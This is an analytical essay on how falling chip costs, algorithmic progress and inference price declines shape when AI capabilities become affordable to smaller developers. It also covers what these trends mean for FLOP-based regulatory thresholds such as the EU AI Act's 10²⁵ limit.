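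Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reports that training computation for notable models has grown 4.3× per year since 2010, slightly slower than 5×. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Individual developers can also depart from the trend. Several of Anthropic's leading models are below 10²⁶ FLOP, so its computation per run has probably grown more slowly than 5× per year, with algorithms accounting for more of its progress. The 5× row would therefore understate the contribution of algorithms at Anthropic.

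### Who crosses when

A threshold has a different crossing date for each budget. Pilz and colleagues describe three groups: large compute investors, who try to advance the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies training models on moderate budgets; and compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals. Every improvement in chips or algorithms helps all three. Under the access effect, large investors can train a model with a new capability first, followed by secondary actors and eventually individuals.

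Their diagrams are conceptual and have no dates on them, but the formula can supply some. If two developers' budgets stay constant at *B*₁ and *B*₂, the poorer one reaches any given capability later by

lag = ln(*B*₁ ÷ *B*₂) ÷ (ln *h* + ln *a*).

The table assumes that the large investor can just afford the $105 million run today (own calculations, *h* = 1.49).

| Budget for one run | Lag with chips only | Lag at *a* = 3 | Lag at *a* = 10 |
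|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 17.4 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| $5,000 | 25.0 years | 6.6 years | 3.7 years |

Over the same years, the performance effect increases what a developer with a larger budget can achieve. By the time $100,000 buys a result that costs $105 million today, $105 million buys one that would cost about $110 billion today. The developer with the smaller budget therefore remains the same number of years behind, even after matching the other's earlier result.

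The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall even as developers spend more on new models. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, and in 2023 OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4.

As the GPT-4 figure suggests, leaders' budgets grow, which widens the lag. With annual gains of 1.49× from chips, 3× from algorithms and 3.5× from spending, a leader's effective compute grows 15.6× per year. A follower with a fixed budget gets only the 4.5× from chips and algorithms, so it needs about 1.8 years to match one year of the leader's growth (own calculation).

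In that calculation, both developers use the same algorithms. Followers who progress at the catch-up rate do better than this, but others may do worse, because leaders increasingly keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

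The lag can disappear when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves accuracy. The performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and everyone eventually reaches the same performance. In contests where rewards depend only on outperforming an opponent, such as algorithmic trading, even a very small lead can stay valuable.

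People can also get a capability without training a model themselves, by paying to use someone else's, downloading one whose developer has released its parameters, or stealing one. The lags in the table are therefore how long a poorer group must wait if it has to train its own model, and in practice many groups will have the capability sooner.

Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures depend on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the large investors who discover it to people who would misuse it. During that time, a leading developer could use its better model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. A government that planned from chip prices alone would expect to have 17 years to prepare before a group with $100,000 could train today's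 frontier model, but adding algorithmic progress shortens that to between two and a half and five years.

### Legal limits fixed in FLOP

Several governments decide which AI models to regulate by the computation used to train them. Under the best-known of these laws, the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities," which puts it in the systemic-risk category (European Commission, *Article 51*, law as it stood in July 2026).

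A limit like this erodes at the rate *a*. Cheaper chips change what a FLOP costs but not how many FLOP a model needs. If a capability takes *n* times the limit today, it will slip below the limit after

ln *n* ÷ ln *a* years.

A model that needs ten times the limit would come within it in 2.1 years if efficiency improved 3× per year, and in one year if it improved 10× per year (own calculations).

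*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) studies how countries could check that nobody is breaking a ban on large training runs, mainly by locating AI chips and verifying what they are used for. It describes the same erosion in terms of chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× per year, a model that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would require only about 1,000 of the same chips in 2024. After two more years at that rate, it would require about 120 (own calculation).

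Smaller runs are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state will be able to split a run across many sites, for example 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. They think it could probably hide each of the smaller clusters. They conclude that inspectors have to either monitor a large share of the world's chips from the start or keep extending their coverage.

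Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 added to this worry. The LessWrong user backslashN discussed it in relation to Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit published algorithms. About 8,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year (own calculation), whereas the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

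Anthropic has recommended a lower limit, 10²⁵ FLOP, since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the reasoning of the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but McCandlish now warns that such a limit can miss capable models. The company recommends the change even though it believes its own training is unusually efficient and that the lower limit would therefore affect it more than most developers. A tenfold cut is a sensible correction, but by the figures above it would delay the same problem by only one or two years.

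Falling chip prices and growing budgets create the opposite problem by pushing more developers over a fixed limit. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler warn that cheaper computation will bring smaller companies under rules meant for the largest ones. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), expect between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

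The hardware-only formula is the right one for forecasting when a small developer will fall under the law, because better algorithms don't make a FLOP cheaper. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10.5 million at the May 2026 rental price and would cost $100,000 at the start of 2038 (own calculation).

A regulator updating the limit therefore has reasons both to raise and to lower it, and the right choice depends on the limit's purpose. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page also provides for adjustments over time.

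A limit meant to catch every model with a fixed dangerous capability should fall by a factor of *a* each year. At 3× per year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that was right in 2023 should have fallen to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by 2026, and a training run of that size costs only about $390,000. If the aim is to catch only the most advanced models, the limit should rise with the largest training runs. At 5× per year, the same 2023 limit would have reached 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, above even the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. After three years, the two limits differ by a factor of more than 3,000 (own calculations).

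Most of the political pressure in Europe has been to raise the limit. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher limit to spare their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models looked set to pass the limit within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In a study of model counts, Epoch AI describes much the same choice for regulators, who can either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the limit.

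Heim and Koessler defend FLOP limits as a first filter because computation is easy to measure before training, and because a developer who uses less of it to escape the rules gets a weaker model if algorithms stay the same. They want regulators to test the models that exceed the limit and base the stricter requirements on the results. The EU's law partly allows for the limit's erosion, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This works if the Commission knows about the model, but helps much less when a small group secretly trains a capable one for a few hundred thousand dollars.

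## When running AI becomes cheaper than a threshold price

The training forecasts so far build a rate of decline from its parts, because nobody sells training runs of a fixed quality at a posted price. Inference prices are easier to observe because companies publish what they charge to run their models. From these, researchers can work out the lowest price of a given result in any month. A forecaster can put the rate at which that lowest price falls straight into the formula without knowing *h* or *a*.

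### A price already includes the chips

What a customer pays for an answer is the cost of the computation multiplied by a markup, which is the price divided by the cost. If the markup shrinks by a factor *m* each year while chips and algorithms improve at the rates *h* and *a*, the price falls each year by a factor of

*d* = *h* × *a* × *m*,

and the crossing time is

*T* = *G* ÷ ln *d*.

Here *a* refers to the computation needed to run a model, which may fall faster or slower than the computation needed to train one.

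A published price decline already reflects cheaper chips, because sellers were paying less for computation when they set those prices. A forecaster used to the training formula may still multiply the decline by *h*, which counts the fall in chip costs twice. If prices fall 13× per year, multiplying by 1.49 gives 19.4×, and the time needed to close a tenfold gap drops from eleven months to nine. The error is larger when prices fall slowly. At 2× per year, a tenfold gap takes 3.3 years to close, and the double counting cuts this to 2.1 years (own calculations).

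Using a price decline as the value of *a* in a training forecast has the same effect. Replacing 3× with 13× moves the date for the $100,000 training run from the start of 2031 to autumn 2028 (own calculation). Part of that change comes from counting cheaper chips twice. Another part may come from shrinking profit margins on inference, which don't affect the cost of training a model.

### Thirteenfold a year

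The 13× figure comes from Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or roughly 13× per year. This is the decline in the cost of the cheapest way to reach each score, so a buyer gets all of it only by switching whenever a cheaper model or setting appears.

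In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at an average cost of 30 cents per question. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost fell by a factor of about 80 per year (own calculation), much faster than average.

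The difference depends partly on how long ago a model first reached the performance level. The price of that level falls by about 75× per year at first, and by 4.7× per year two years later. The subject matters too, with declines of 7× to 10× per year on game puzzles and 16× to 19× on mathematics. Prices also don't always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the cost of a given result on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat period would have predicted the crossing much too late.

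Dividing 13 by the 1.49× improvement in chips leaves about 8.7×, or 10× if chips improve by only 1.3× (own calculations). This remainder includes both algorithmic progress and the change in markups. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If a company charges five times its costs, competition can make the price fall fivefold, but after that the price can keep falling only if costs do.

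Some of the remaining 8.7× may also be hardware progress. The 1.49× figure measures arithmetic, but the speed of a running model often depends on how fast chips can read their memory and communicate with each other. Epoch AI's *Publications* page gives a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. If that extra growth did not raise the cost per unit of arithmetic, chips for this kind of work improved by about 2.6× per dollar (1.49 × 4.6 / 2.6). That would leave only 4.9× of the 13× for algorithms and margins (own calculation). The estimate covers one year and one kind of use, so it is stronger evidence that 8.7× is too high for algorithms than that 4.9× is right.

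### Open-weight models as a control for margins

Sellers rarely disclose their margins, which makes it hard to separate changes in margins from technical progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) do this by looking at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. If one company charges far more than the computation costs, another can host the same model for less, which isn't possible with a model that only OpenAI can run. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* explains that competition between hosts should push prices toward the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request.

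Gundlach and colleagues collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens it had used on a test. A token is a word or part of a word, and companies bill per million tokens. They estimated how fast the cost of a test fell for models with the same score. For their main results, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

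They found the algorithmic part by dividing the decline for open-weight models by the yearly improvement in hardware, which they put at 1.43×. The table gives the result for GPQA Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. We calculated the last column ourselves.

| Test | Price fall, all models | Price fall, open-weight models | After removing hardware | Left for margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
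| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 4.6× | 3.2× | 1.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The total is the hardware factor multiplied by the last two columns. For AIME, 1.43 × 3.3 × 2.5 is 11.7, apart from rounding. Open-weight prices fell at nearly the same rate on both tests, so almost all of the difference between 5.3× and 11.7× is in the last column. An earlier analysis, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, also found that open-weight prices fell more slowly than prices overall and more evenly across levels of quality.

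The choice of hardware rate hardly matters. Using 1.3× or 1.49× instead of 1.43× leaves between 3.1× and 3.6× for algorithmic progress (own calculation). Sampling error matters more, since the 90% interval for algorithmic progress is 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond and 1.4× to 7.9× on AIME. On a third test, of software engineering, the data are too limited to rule out no progress.

The result also depends on excluding models that offered poor value. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2× per year, less than the improvement in chips alone. The 3× rate therefore describes the best offers on the market. It is suitable for forecasting when someone will first be able to buy a result below a certain price, but not what a typical customer will pay.

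Prices for open-weight models also include margins. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that is among the cheapest hosts of its own open models, reported a theoretical profit of 545% over its costs, which would mean it charged about 6.5 times what it spent. The real margin was lower, because the figure assumes that DeepSeek gave no discounts and billed all use at the rate for its more expensive model.

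A changing markup biases the estimate, but a constant one, however high, cancels out when one year's price is divided by the next. If competition had eliminated a 6.5-fold markup over two years, that alone would have cut prices by 2.5× per year, and the algorithmic part of the GPQA Diamond decline would shrink from 3.2× to about 1.3× (own calculation). Nobody has shown that this happened, but the open-weight comparison can't exclude it.

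Subsidies work in the opposite direction. In a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye, Nils Lehr asked how they had accounted for AI companies' investor-funded losses. If a company sells at cost this year and at half of cost next year, a 13× fall in its price means its costs fell by only 6.5×. Growing subsidies make technical progress look faster than it is, shrinking subsidies make it look slower, and a subsidy that covers a constant share of cost leaves the rate unchanged.

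Even a constant subsidy affects the date, though. If customers pay half of what an answer costs to produce, the price will fall below a threshold early and may rise back above it when the subsidy ends. Independent hosts of open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss than a developer trying to win users, so their prices are probably a safer guide to which prices will last.

### A tenfold gap, measured in several ways

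Suppose an AI company charges $1,000 for a job that a person does for $100. If only cheaper chips lowered the price, and the company passed on all the savings, the price would reach $100 in 5.8 years. If the price fell 13-fold per year, it would take less than eleven months. Estimates based on other published rates differ widely, mainly because researchers have measured the price of different things.

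Price per token is the easiest measure to look up. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given level of performance fell by between 9× and 900× per year, with a rate of 40× for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. But the cost of an answer can fall more slowly, because newer models often use far more tokens to reason before answering. If the price per token falls tenfold while the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates, which are per test rather than per token, are lower than Epoch AI's.

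When the threshold is crossed also depends on who is buying. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how list prices vary with capability across all the models on sale, rather than following only the cheapest. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of about 1.67 per year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). Prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones at about the same price.

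At that rate, a company that kept using one model would wait about 33 years for a tenfold cut (own calculation). Zhu's index also stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026. Rents for H100 chips rose sharply in that period, which may be part of the reason, but Zhu does not test this.

The waiting times below are our own calculations.

| What the forecaster follows | Yearly fall | Time to close a tenfold gap |
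|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Price per token across models on sale (Zhu) | 1.67× | 4.5 years |
| Cheapest way to a score first reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7× | 18 months |
| Cost of a GPQA Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3× | 17 months |
| Cheapest way to a score, average over five tests (Roodman) | 13× | 11 months |
| Price per token at GPT-4's level in science (Epoch AI) | 40× | 7 months |
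| Cheapest way to a newly reached score (Roodman and Bye) | 75× | 6 months |

For a buyer willing to switch models, six to eighteen months is a fair range for a capability that already exists, with newly reached capabilities near the short end. The range does not apply to the cost of always using the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by 3× to 18× per year, because the record holders were larger and reasoned for longer. The price of "the best AI" may therefore never fall to a fixed threshold, even while each capability gets cheaper after it first appears.

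Most employers care about the cost of a finished task, which is also the least well measured. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, estimates that the cost per benchmark task fell about thirtyfold in a year. The first version of Zhu's paper also reported a result per task, but the November version withdraws it. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The resulting estimates are so uncertain that the cost per task could have risen or fallen. The estimates also can't be used to refute Roodman's figure of 13×, because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data.

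### Paying less than a worker

On many tasks, the price of AI is already far below the wage. METR has timed skilled people on a set of mostly technical tasks and recorded which of the tasks AI agents can complete. A 2026 analysis of those data looked at tasks of about the length at which each model succeeds half the time. In the successful runs, the computation cost roughly 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share did not rise as newer models took on longer tasks. With spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months, hardly slower than without the cap.

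Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had concluded from METR's data that the hourly cost of the leading agents was probably rising. He took the budget at which extra spending stopped helping much and divided it by the length of task the model completed half the time. That budget also covers successes on much longer tasks, so his hourly figure is too high. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 for tasks of that length. The 3% figure seems a better guide to what an employer would pay for a success.

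Ord also pointed out that inference costs recur with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls quickly.

The 3% leaves out failures and the cost of finding them. Suppose an attempt costs *p*, checking it costs *v*, the AI succeeds with probability *r*, and a person who charges *w* takes over after a failure. The expected cost of a finished task is

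*p* + *v* + (1 − *r*) × *w*,

which is less than *w* only if

*p* < *r* × *w* − *v*.

The right-hand side is the real threshold for the price of an attempt, and it can be far below the wage. If an AI succeeds at the $100 job half the time and checking costs $20, an attempt has to cost less than $30. A price that starts at $1,000 and falls 13× per year reaches $30 in 16 months, compared with eleven months to reach $100. If checking costs $45, the threshold is $5 and the wait is about two years. If checking costs $50 or more, using the AI never saves money, however low its price falls (own calculations). A higher success rate would help in that case.

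At 3% of the wage, an attempt at this job costs $3. With $20 of checking, the finished task costs $73 on average, and a thirteenfold cut in the price of AI would lower that only to about $70 (own calculation). For tasks like these, the date when AI becomes worth using depends much more on reliability and the cost of checking than on either rate in the combined model.

Over a whole project, whether agents or people are better value depends on the budget, because agents do well at first but run out of ideas sooner than people. In July 2026, METR published thresholds of up to $3,000 for the NanoGPT speedrun. Above these budgets, which METR calls expenditure horizons, people are the better value. The thresholds rely on an estimate that people cut training time by 1% for about every $2,500 of labour.

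Cheaper inference would not raise those horizons much, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments account for 80%, a thirteenfold fall in the price of tokens cuts the total cost by only 18% (own calculation). The newer models in the trial, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found some real improvement, but the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found none, so no discount would have made the older models competitive.

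Work outside such tests may be harder still. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its staff's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Setting up a system can cost more than running it. In the MIT study *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when American firms would save money by automating visual tasks, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. After including the cost of building and maintaining a computer-vision system for each task, they found that automation would save money on tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for such work. A small bakery spends too little on these checks to recover the cost of a custom system. If system costs halved every year, machines would be cheaper for half of the tasks by 2026, and people would still be cheaper for some of them in 2042.

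Those dates assume a system trained for a particular job. General-purpose models can now interpret images with little special training, which removes part of the fixed cost, so the later dates are probably too pessimistic about AI. But connecting a model to a firm's cameras and records still costs money, and a small firm has fewer tasks to spread that cost over. A large bakery chain could therefore cross the wage threshold years before an independent shop, even if both pay the same price per token.

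## Why the two rates are not independent

The combined formula adds ln *h* and ln *a* as if the supply of computation had no effect on algorithmic progress. That assumption can be wrong for two reasons. Some algorithmic improvements save a lot of computation in large training runs and almost none in small ones, so *a* depends on the size of the run. Researchers also need computation to find and test new algorithms, so *a* would probably fall if computation grew more slowly.

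### Savings that depend on the size of the run

An innovation's gain is the computation the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by what the new method needs. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with the computation used, though forecasters usually treat it as a constant.

The best evidence on these innovations comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study of language models had put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000×. To find out which inventions produced it, the team trained a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time. Most made little difference. A better way of encoding word order was worth 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17× and the learning-rate schedule less than 1.05×. Even after adding the switch to the modern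 network design and other people's estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and text encoding, the team could explain a gain of only about 60×.

They found most of the rest by comparing whole designs at several sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before 2017, reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates all the pieces of a passage to each other at once. To predict text as well as a modern Transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A November 2026 revision of the paper changes these figures to 7.9 and 29 times. The gap between a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one, however, hardly changed with size.

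The gap can widen like this if prediction errors fall at different rates. A model's loss, *L*, typically falls toward a minimum as a power of the computation, *C*:

*L* − *L*(min) = *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

Setting the losses of the old and new methods equal, and solving for the ratio of their computation, gives

gain = constant × *C*^(*α*(new) ÷ *α*(old) − 1),

where *C* is the computation used with the new method. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If the new method's exponent is 20% higher, the gain grows as computation to the power 0.2. The measured gaps between LSTMs and Transformers imply a power of about 0.4 (own calculation).

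The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between a bigger model and more training data. A rule published in 2020 favoured bigger models too strongly, and the "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction mathematically, rather than measuring it by experiment, and found that it was 3.7× at the scale of 2023's leading models and nearly 10× at the scale of 2025's.

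Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for the 2023 frontier, gave the total used earlier, 6,930× or 2.23× per year. The revision lowers the total to 3,360×, or 2.1× per year, and scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For 2025, at about 10²³ FLOP, the first version gave 21,400×, with 91% from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

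These totals extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The 2023 figure extends the trend to runs over 400,000 times larger than the one where the team measured the 26× gap, and the 2025 figure to runs about three million times larger (own calculations). In the revised paper's sensitivity tests, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Over eleven years, that range works out to 1.8× to 2.6× per year (own calculation), so the yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total. The researchers also concede that better settings might have helped the LSTM. Developers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but few have done the same for LSTMs.

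*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's XLab, provides one rough check at a larger scale. It uses published translation results to estimate that the Transformer's gain over earlier designs was 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend from the small experiments gives 91× for 2017, so the extrapolation may be too steep, although translation is a different task and some of the older systems weren't LSTMs.

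### The Chicago experiments

The XLab group divided innovations into those that need a lot of computation to be useful ("compute-dependent") and those that help at any size ("compute-independent"). They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention, in which the model relates each piece of text to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent. From published results, they credited mixture-of-experts with a gain of 7× to 11× and sparse attention with 4.8× to 7×. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, both classed as compute-independent, gave gains of about 1.7× each.

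They then trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without some of these innovations. A gain below 1× means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
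| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods did badly in the small model and had a gain of about 1× in the larger one. Their gains in the larger model may be higher than the table shows, because both reached a lower loss than the baseline there, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1×.

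The last row fits the classification less well, because the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. All the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full-size version of the model would need about 600,000, so these methods may mainly speed up early learning. The experiments support the idea that gains vary with size, but they cover too narrow a range to show which innovations would remain as useful in a frontier model.

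### Progress without new discoveries

A scale-dependent innovation can make algorithms appear to improve every year even after researchers have stopped inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, whose training computation grows as fast as it has for leading models. Their efficiency doesn't improve relative to an ordinary Transformer, but it improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, only because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger size.

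The second result depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found larger gains, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates of the gain's size conflict, but in both studies it grows with computation.

Forethought also compares two ways of counting progress from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency doubles about every seven months if training runs grow as they did historically, but only about every 13 months if they stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed size comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which a developer who already uses Transformers can't do again.

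### What a smaller run does to the saving

This matters for a small budget because reproducing an old capability takes a smaller and smaller run. Suppose someone invents a method with a gain of 10× at 10²⁶ FLOP, so that a run of that size does as well as an old-style run of 10²⁷. Its gain varies as computation to the power 0.2. A developer who only wants to match the old 10²⁶ FLOP model will use a fraction *x* of that computation, and at that size the gain is 10 × *x*^0.2. The new run matches the old one when

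*x* × 10 × *x*^0.2 = 1,

which gives

*x* = 10^(−1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 0.147.

The real saving is therefore about 6.8×, because the cheaper run is smaller and the method saves less on smaller runs. The $105 million run would cost $15.4 million instead of $10.5 million. If better chips alone lowered the cost after that, it would fall to $100,000 in 12.6 years instead of 11.7 (own calculations).

One such innovation delays the crossing by about a year, and several delay it further. Suppose researchers find a new method each year, and each method's gain is 3× at 10²⁶ FLOP and varies as computation to the power 0.2. Each innovation shrinks the run, which reduces the gain from the next. The first five would cut computation by 2.5×, 2.1×, 1.9×, 1.7× and 1.6×, or 27× in total, whereas five constant gains of 3× would cut it by 243×. With chips improving 1.49× per year, the $100,000 crossing would take about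 seven and a half years instead of five (own calculations).

That example is deliberately harsh, since five such innovations in a row would depend on size far more strongly than the whole change from LSTMs to Transformers did. Some gains may instead be larger for small runs. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering the training data helps small runs but becomes less useful with more computation, until using all the data works best. Since *a* includes better data, a developer with $100,000 might get more than the average benefit from data improvements.

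Scale dependence would also make legal limits on training computation last longer. A limit erodes at the rate *a* only if new algorithms work as well below the limit as they do at the frontier. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, partly because its drafters expected the computation needed for any given capability to fall 3× per year. If much of that 3× comes from ever larger runs, the cap would last longer and there would be less need to restrict research. This reasoning is sound for pretraining but much less certain for the reinforcement learning that now follows it, because nobody has published a measurement of how the gain from that stage changes with scale.

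### Finding better algorithms takes computation

The size of a run affects how much an innovation helps, and may also affect whether researchers discover it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the biggest innovations are hard to find without a lot of computation, because they can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Josephson, who worked on the Chicago study, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far.

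Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had already objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also pointed out that progress hadn't slowed even though fewer organisations could afford runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment is now a different thing at a leading laboratory. One on a few hundred H100s is tiny next to a frontier run, but it still costs far more than most outside researchers can afford and is probably large enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain.

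Whitfill and colleagues turn the dependence into an equation. With *A* for the level of algorithmic efficiency and *E* for the computation spent on experiments, they assume that

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find. If *E* grows by a constant factor each year, progress settles at a steady rate:

ln *a* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × ln(yearly growth factor of *E*).

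Algorithmic progress is then proportional to the growth of computation on a logarithmic scale. If that growth halves, so does ln *a*.

The researchers used the model to forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, agents first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

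Research also needs people. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, halving the growth of computation reduced the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Task length also depends directly on training computation, so algorithmic progress itself slows less. If computation initially grows 5× per year, halving its growth reduces ln *a* by just under a third with their values for OpenAI (own calculation).

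The table shows our own calculations for the $100,000 example under both versions. Each starts from *a* = 3 with research computation growing 5× per year, and *h* stays at 1.49. In the second version, staff make up two-thirds of the research input and grow 1.6× per year throughout.

| Yearly growth in research computation | *a* if research needs only computation | Wait | *a* if it needs computation and staff | Wait |
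|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (recent frontier growth) | 3× | 4.6 years | 3× | 4.6 years |
| 2.2× (half as fast on a logarithmic scale) | 1.7× | 7.3 years | 2.1× | 6.0 years |
| 1.49× (cheaper chips, constant budgets) | 1.3× | 10.4 years | 1.8× | 7.1 years |

The later dates are probably a little pessimistic, because algorithmic progress would take some time to settle at its new, slower rate.

The table depends on the assumption that experiments limit research, and the evidence for that is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, task length rose roughly linearly with training computation on logarithmic scales. This supports their assumption about how training computation affects a finished model, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive the discovery of algorithms. We can't tell from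 the historical record either, because staff, budgets and computation all grew together. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips.

DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. Despite American restrictions on chip exports, it trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and V3 matched or beat Llama. But Llama was an inefficient baseline, and Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek therefore made progress with limited computation, though it still had enough for methods that a group with $100,000 might not have been able to use.

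Forethought also concludes that proposals to slow algorithmic research while letting training runs keep growing may not work well, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at modern scale that researchers could hardly miss it.

### How often laboratories measure their progress

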